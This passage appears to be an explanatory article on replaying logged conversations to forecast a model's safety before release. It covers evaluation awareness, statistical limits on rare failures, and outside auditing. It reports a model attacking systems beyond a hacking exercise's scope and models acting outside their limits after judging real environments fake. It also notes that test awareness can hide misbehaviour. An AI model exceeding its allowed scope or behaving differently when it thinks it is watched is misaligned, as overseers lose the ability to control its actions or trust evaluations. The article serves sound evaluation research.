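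In the comments on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reader asked what triggers awareness of being tested during replay. The respondent pointed to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. These surprises also happen in real use, and the respondent suggested that they explain why GPT-5.2 mentioned tests less often in replay than in production.

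Awareness was much more common in the later Codex replays, where OpenAI found signs of it in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on the head-to-head realism test, in which the judge mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in replay and production.

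Awareness of being tested could have affected the comparison between Astra and Sol. Astra showed such awareness in about 5,200 tasks. If it would have seriously misbehaved with a real user in just 39 more of them (0.75%), its count of serious flags would have matched Sol's 73. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task where either model showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check would miss cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it. This may affect Astra more, because OpenAI reports that it has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning.

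According to the Astra card, two outside groups had the same difficulty with their own tests. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

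Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the network might be fake, so it might not have attacked systems it believed were real. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits. An evaluator therefore can't discard a failure just because the model thought it was in a test.

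The figures for Astra may not carry over to its successor, which is the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Attacks, guarantees and private logs

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI states that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than that would take about 600,000 replies without one. OpenAI presents replaying logged conversations as an addition to red-teaming, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear when one million are replayed. Replaying more conversations would help find rare accidental failures but would help less with attacks, because old logs contain only the attacks people tried on the old model.

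A binomial bound from replay is valid for the old traffic, run in the replay environment and scored by the grader used. Extending it to the new deployment requires assuming a limit on how much the prompts shift, as in any other test, and a second limit on the error from the environment. The published errors suggest possible values for these limits, but they come from only a few releases. If an evaluator records the largest forecast error for each release, and the releases are exchangeable, the next release has a 1 in 4 chance of a larger error than any of the previous three. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 previous releases. Exchangeability is also doubtful when the developer keeps changing the method, even if the changes are improvements.

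Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main experiment. The company chose which conversations to include, wrote the graders and measured the production rates. It registered the forecasts on a public site, which limits how far it could adjust them afterwards, and the researchers disclosed corrections that weakened their own results. Sheahan and Carroll want other developers to check public collections against their own private logs, which would show whether WildChat predicts how other companies' models behave. An auditor with controlled access to the logs could also draw the sample independently and have people check the graders' labels.
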